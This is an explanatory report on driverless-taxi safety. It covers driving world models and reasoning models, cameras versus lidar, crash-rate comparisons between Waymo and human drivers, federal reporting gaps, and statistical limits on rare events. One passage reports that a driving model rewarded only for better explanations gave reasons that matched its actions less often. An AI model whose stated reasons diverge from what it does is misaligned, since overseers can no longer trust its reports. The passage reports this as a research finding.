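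Baidu already uses Apollo World to test and train the software for its robotaxis. Lucia reports that each new version of the software needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road testing on average, and Baidu hopes to reduce that distance. Apollo World could simulate the same distance in a week, but Baidu has not published how well its results predict failures on the road. Neither Baidu nor Waymo has released a comparison of how its cars perform on public roads before and after training with its world model.

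### Models that reason about a scene

A driver who has never seen a burst water main can still work out that the road beneath the water may have collapsed. Developers hope that language models can make similar inferences, because these models have learned about water, roads and police officers from text and images unrelated to driving. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of the scene, and produces a path for the car.

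NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are of this kind. *Alpamayo-R1* describes 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and 700,000 video clips with explanations. Each explanation links a decision to something visible at the time, for example that the car is moving right because construction barriers block its lane. Explanations in earlier collections were often vague, such as that the car should be cautious.

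On difficult recorded scenes, the best of the model's six proposed paths averaged 0.87 metres from the path the car actually took, compared with 0.99 metres for a similar model that didn't write explanations. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, it left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the other model. It had close encounters with other road users in 3% of cases rather than 4%, but that is a difference of about one scene, well within the margin of error.

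The third test was on city streets, where the model drove a test car without anyone having to intervene. The researchers did not report how far it drove or what obstacles it met, so the drive shows that the model can run in a real car but provides little evidence of how it handles rare situations.

An explanation can also be good without guiding the car. When the researchers rewarded the model only for better explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the model's actions fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement between explanation and action raised the share to 85%, but the car would still sometimes give a sensible reason and do something else. Pony.ai's network, which states an intention with each action, could have the same problem.

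In June 2026 NVIDIA (2026) introduced a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 32 billion parameters. Developers can use it outside the car to label recordings and train smaller models. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, describes a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and can run on a car's own computer. Closed-loop training improved its simulated driving by 48.9% over the best version without such training.

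Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path. A car at 65 miles an hour travels up to 5.5 metres in that time. The system is fast enough to decide whether a lane is closed, but slow for an emergency. 魏帅 reports that Wang Liang, Baidu's chief driving architect, wants safety decisions within a thirtieth of a second, when the same car would have travelled about one metre. A robotaxi would therefore probably need a faster system as well. Waymo already combines a slower language-based component with a fast one.

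To save time, the new model writes an explanation only when it needs one. This is sensible on an empty road, but it brings back the problem of false confidence, because the model may not reason about a closed lane that it has mistaken for an ordinary one. Waymo uses its vision-language component in cars that carry the public, but it has not published how the same cars perform without the component, so the best evidence that reasoning helps still comes from tests.

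### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo and the main Chinese operators also use lidar. One argument for cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, and road authorities design signs, signals and cones for human eyes. Cameras are also cheap, which matters to a company that wants to sell millions of cars. Elon Musk has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between lidar and camera readings when they conflict.

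Lidar's main advantage with an unfamiliar object is that it measures distance without recognising the object. A pair of cameras can measure distance from the small shift in an object's position between two images, but the error grows with the square of the distance. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, a focal length of 2,000 pixels and an error of a quarter of a pixel in matching the images, the distance error is about one metre at 50 metres and four metres at 100 metres. Lidar is typically accurate to a few centimetres at both distances, and it works in the dark.

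Tesla trains a network to estimate distance from many cameras and successive frames. Its occupancy network, presented in 2022, uses camera images alone to estimate which parts of the surrounding space are filled. This can work much better than simple geometry, but measuring an unfamiliar object then depends on training data again.

Disagreement between sensors is a difficulty, but it can also be a warning that one of them is wrong. Suppose cameras and lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. If a tenth of the obstacles that one misses are also missed by the other, both will miss one in 10,000. That rate is a hundred times worse, but still ten times better than either sensor alone.

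Lidar is likely to help most with solid objects such as tree limbs, poles and stalled cars. It helps less with floodwater and pits, which are hard for both cameras and lidar to detect, and with road closures and hand signals, which are hard to interpret.

Lucia reports that Yang Ze, who leads Baidu's work on world models, defended combining cameras with lidar because the two together give the system more information than cameras alone. But much of the research on rare scenes, including Waymo's own test set, uses only cameras, so its results may understate what a car with lidar could do.

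The road record can't yet settle the argument over lidar. Tesla had driven nearly two million driverless miles by the end of September 2026, so it would have met a once-in-a-million-mile obstacle about twice. Even with a hundred times as many miles, comparing Tesla directly with Waymo would be difficult because their cars differ in much more than their sensors. A better experiment would run the same software design with and without lidar on the same rare scenes. Until someone publishes one, lidar looks like worthwhile protection for a driverless car, since cameras have no comparable way to measure an object that the network fails to recognise.

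### Can data and scale be enough?

Those who expect scale to be enough point out that failures in Waymo's simulations fell as its researchers added computing power and data. They also argue that growing fleets collect more examples, and that simulation can then turn one encounter into thousands of variations.

Philip Koopman challenged this reasoning in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argued that engineers can't make a car safe by fixing surprises one at a time if there is an enormous number of different surprises, each of them very rare. The number of kinds matters as much as how often surprises happen, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds shows. In both, a car meets something unusual every 1,000 miles:

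| | 1,000 kinds, each once in 1 million miles | 100,000 kinds, each once in 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds that Waymo's fleet would meet in a month | nearly all | 19% |
| Kinds it would meet in 200 million miles | all | 86% |
| New kinds still appearing after 200 million miles | none | about 90 a day |

If there are fewer kinds of rare situation, a company could collect examples of all of them within months. If there are more, its cars would still meet dozens of new situations every day after driving as far as Waymo has. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, partly because the answer depends on what counts as a different kind.

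Generalisation is also the best reply to Koopman. A network that has learned to avoid limbs, ladders and mattresses will probably avoid a sofa, so it doesn't need an example of every object. World models and language models extend this by drawing on knowledge from outside driving. A network that generalised this way would need far fewer lessons to cover the 100,000 kinds.

Missy Cummings doubts that networks generalise in the right way. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), she argued that driving networks, like language models, make statistical guesses without understanding the situation, so they can't reason well under uncertainty. The newest models partly address this by working through causes, which makes them somewhat better at difficult scenes. But the Alpamayo experiments also support Cummings, because rewarding the model only for good explanations made its actions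 match those explanations less often. Wang, at Baidu, partly agrees with her, describing end-to-end models as less predictable and virtual testing as a way to catch their problems before they reach the road.

Supporters of scale can also argue that people are poor at handling surprises. Drivers panic, and every year some drive into floods. A robotaxi only has to do better than that, and a lesson from one car can reach the whole fleet overnight. Critics can answer that most people do well in many of the situations that robotaxis mishandle, such as a row of cones or a worker's wave, without having practised each variation.

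Scale is likely to work for situations that recur often enough for a fleet to collect examples. For a fleet of Waymo's size, these include situations that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime. The critics are more persuasive about situations the fleet has never met, where success depends on generalisation that researchers have shown only in small tests. Companies could help settle the dispute by publishing how often their cars fail when they first encounter a new kind of obstacle. If that rate fell as the networks grew, it would be strong evidence for scale. If only repeated failures fell, that would support Koopman, because the cars would still be learning to handle each kind of obstacle separately.

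## How often driverless taxis crash, and what the figures leave out

No robotaxi company publishes how often its cars fail when they first encounter a new kind of obstacle. The best published safety figures cover crashes. They suggest that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but they leave out most of the failures in closed lanes, at school buses and at dark traffic lights, because those usually ended without a collision.

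### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its published rates imply these totals:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
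|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals show how much chance could have affected Waymo's counts, but they treat the human rates as exactly known and don't allow for errors in the comparison itself. The totals include every crash in which something touched a moving or stopped Waymo, whoever was at fault, but leave out crashes into legally parked Waymos.

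The human baseline comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

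The serious-injury figure is the least certain. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes by the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles. The total was still three after another 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 20. The cars may have done extremely well, but some crashes from 2026 may also be missing, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it and lists it as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

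The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected. It had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, against 169 expected, and many of the 88 were presumably cars running into the back of a Waymo. Single-vehicle crashes are the most relevant to unusual obstacles, because they include collisions with poles and barriers. Waymo had two with injuries, against 72 expected. Its cars have hit poles and gates, but mostly at low speed.

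Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites their finding of 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo (2025) reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The overall reduction has barely changed while the distance has grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities, so early luck can't explain it.

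### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with the crash reports that all driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They removed about a quarter, in which the car was off public roads, a person was driving, or the event was one they did not consider a crash. They then read each remaining report and judged that in 78% of the incidents, a reasonable person would not have told the police.

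That left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

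The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS baseline is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense districts its cars serve. Waymo's method is fairer in principle, but its result depends heavily on weighting those districts correctly. Even compared with the IIHS baseline, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes.

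The IIHS study provides little evidence about collisions with fixed objects. It found one that a person would have reported to the police. That rate is 85% below that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 98% lower to 9% higher. Waymo's barrier recall listed 16 collisions with chains and gates in roughly the same period, whereas the study's sample had only nine fixed-object crashes across all companies. The researchers excluded crashes on private property, where many gates stand, and minor contacts such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. These exclusions make the comparison with human drivers fairer, but they also remove some of the clearest examples of robotaxis failing to handle unusual obstacles.

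Insurance claims are a different check, because people usually claim against whoever they think caused the crash. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results as 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's involvement makes this study less independent than the IIHS study, though the results of both are in the same direction.

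These findings may not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human drivers working for ride-hailing companies. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often.

### Empty cars, drunk drivers and bad weather

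An empty car has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this could artificially lower the injury rate. The effect is real, since 81% of the crashes with empty Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied ones. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did, which supports this reply.

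The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Swiss Re tested the effect of older cars by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average is the right baseline for asking whether replacing today's drivers would prevent injuries, but it is a lower standard than most passengers would set for a professional driver.

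Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's cities have little snow, and the company suspends service in some of the worst storms, when human drivers are still having crashes. This probably favours Waymo, but only slightly, because such storms are rare. The figures are also not adjusted for time of day, which may work against Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and driving late at night is generally more dangerous.

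### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order, which took effect in 2021, requires the federal crash reports. A company must report a crash if its driving system was engaged within the 30 seconds before it and the crash caused, or allegedly caused, death, injury or property damage. At first, any physical contact counted. Since 16 June 2025, property damage has had to exceed a threshold close to those states use for police reports.

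Companies sent NHTSA 927 crash reports in the year to June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Most reports describe very minor crashes. In 41% of Waymo's collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

A car that does something dangerous without causing a crash usually doesn't appear in these reports at all:

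| Event | In the federal crash reports? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo hits a pole in Phoenix, May 2024 | Yes | Crash report, recall |
| Waymos pass stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | No | Video, citations, recall |
| Waymos make 1,593 long stops in San Francisco, December 2025 | Only if another vehicle hit one | Video, filings to the state |
| Waymos enter closed freeway lanes 11 times, autumn 2026 | No | Recall, state order |

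NHTSA can investigate any of these events if it hears about them, but that often depends on a passer-by or a bus camera recording them. California's new rule requires companies to report stuck cars, but only those that a person has to retrieve or drive away. Companies must also say whether a car stopped on rail tracks and whether several were stuck at once. The rule would have missed nearly all the long stops in San Francisco's power cut because they didn't meet that condition.

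The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, though Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without mileage figures, nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash. The institute wants a national system that covers crashes and mileage. Waymo supports standard reporting that would include airbag deployments and a scale of injuries.

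### The records of Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

For about a year, Tesla was the only company to withhold every description of its robotaxi crashes from the public. It told NHTSA that the descriptions were confidential business information and that publishing them would cause it "financial harm", according to Electrek (2026). In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 descriptions it had filed by then. Other drivers had caused most of the crashes, often by hitting the Tesla from behind or sideswiping it, so Tesla had been withholding evidence in its own favour.

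By October 2025 NHTSA (2025) had opened an audit of Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The crash-reporting order also covers driver-assistance systems, so these were not necessarily robotaxi crashes.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal reports up to September 2026, 24 of them with no safety employee aboard. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by then, so they had about 12 crashes per million miles. That is three times the human rate in the IIHS study, but Tesla's figure may include crashes too minor for a person to report. If only 22% were serious enough to report, as IIHS found for earlier reports from other companies, Tesla's rate would be about 2.7 per million, below the human rate.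 The share is probably higher now that the federal order excludes the most trivial crashes. The post's claim that Tesla's robotaxis are less safe than human drivers is therefore possible but unproven.

Several Tesla robotaxi crashes involved the kinds of obstacles that robotaxis handle badly. In July 2025 a car in Austin got stuck, and a remote operator took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* gives the speeds as 8 to 9 miles an hour and reports that the safety employee in the first car had minor injuries. TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* reports that a Tesla robotaxi also drove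 through bollards.

In September 2026 a driverless Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles an hour. One of its two passengers later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. This is probably the one injury crash among the 24 that Motorhead counted. One injury crash in two million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles, so Tesla's rate could be much lower than Waymo's 0.67 or several times as high.

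Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the Tesla. In four of them, the car had first stopped or been unable to continue. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox include no such crash, largely because their remote staff don't normally drive the cars. The five crashes show that driving a stuck car remotely carries its own risks. Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, and that the two with injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard.

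Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them serious enough to report to the police, but its crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage. It filed several recalls in 2025. One in May followed a collision in Las Vegas in which a Zoox vehicle wrongly predicted another car's movement. Later that month, an electric scooter rider ran into a Zoox in San Francisco and fell beside it. The vehicle started moving again, then stopped without touching the rider a second time. Zoox recalled its software to keep vehicles still in such cases. The fault resembles the one that led a Cruise car to drag a woman in 2023. In December, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they could cross the centre line near junctions.

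Chinese operators publish distances driven and general claims about safety, but no crash data that outsiders could use to calculate a comparable crash rate. Baidu's count of "liability accidents" presumably includes only crashes that were its cars' fault, a much more lenient measure than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause in only ten of its 64 crashes.

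### The rule of three

Deaths are too rare for ordinary crash statistics to be of much use, but we can still estimate how dangerous a fleet with no deaths could be. If a harm occurs independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no events in *n* miles is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

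The driverless Waymos in the IIHS study had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, or 60 per billion. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 22 per billion. The Waymo results were therefore compatible with a fatal crash rate nearly three times the human one. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars were safer would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

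Waymo has now driven twice that far, but the rule applies only when there have been no events, and companies have reported two deaths to NHTSA. If both were in crashes involving Waymos, the company would have had two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, compared with the six expected at the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to test its effect on deaths. Testing its effect on more common harms takes far fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles as enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions.

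Five million miles without a collision involving the defect behind the Cruise dragging would have ruled out only rates above one such collision per 1.7 million miles. Cruise later estimated a far lower rate.

The same reasoning applies to occasions as well as miles. Rivers reported that the 11 incursions into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 caused no collisions. Dividing three by 11 gives an upper limit of 27% for the chance of a collision on each occasion, and an exact calculation, which is better for so few events, gives 24%. Both figures assume that the incursions were independent, but three of them happened in the same closure.

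Software updates also weaken the evidence from past miles. Waymo combines all its driverless miles since the service began, because dividing them by software version would leave too few crashes in each group. This is reasonable for estimating the service's average safety, but the August 2025 release introduced a school-bus fault that earlier driving could not have revealed.

### Fewer injuries, but stranger mistakes

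Human drivers injure people mostly through common failings such as speeding, driving drunk and missing red lights. Robotaxis don't drive drunk or get distracted by phones, and they can monitor every direction at once. Waymo says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, nearly half of which would have been collisions with other vehicles at intersections. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still drive past cones that almost any attentive person would obey.

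Mistakes with unusual obstacles could get much worse and barely change the overall figure. If they had caused another 50 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the reduction compared with human drivers would have been 77% instead of 82%. Waymo would still have looked far safer, although the additional people hurt might have been road workers and children getting off school buses.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of state road safety officials, thinks the public judges robotaxis too harshly. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect them to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths a year. Smart Cities Dive suggests that news of incidents involving flooding and school buses may overshadow the crash record. Adkins's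 objection is reasonable when a single video leads to calls for banning the whole service. By Waymo's figures, if average human drivers replaced its cars, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles driven.

Regulators have good reasons to act on a specific fault even in a fleet that is safe overall. A company can correct the fault in every car at once, which is impossible with human carelessness. Waiting for enough injuries to show up in the statistics would also mean letting preventable ones happen. And the average may not cover the danger. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so its 95% reduction in serious crashes is not evidence against California's finding that the company's freeway driving was an imminent hazard.

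A restriction does more harm when it prevents more safe driving. Suspending all of Waymo's service to deal with closed freeway lanes would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented, if passengers had switched to ordinary cars. California stopped only the freeway trips and let the cars continue on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest.
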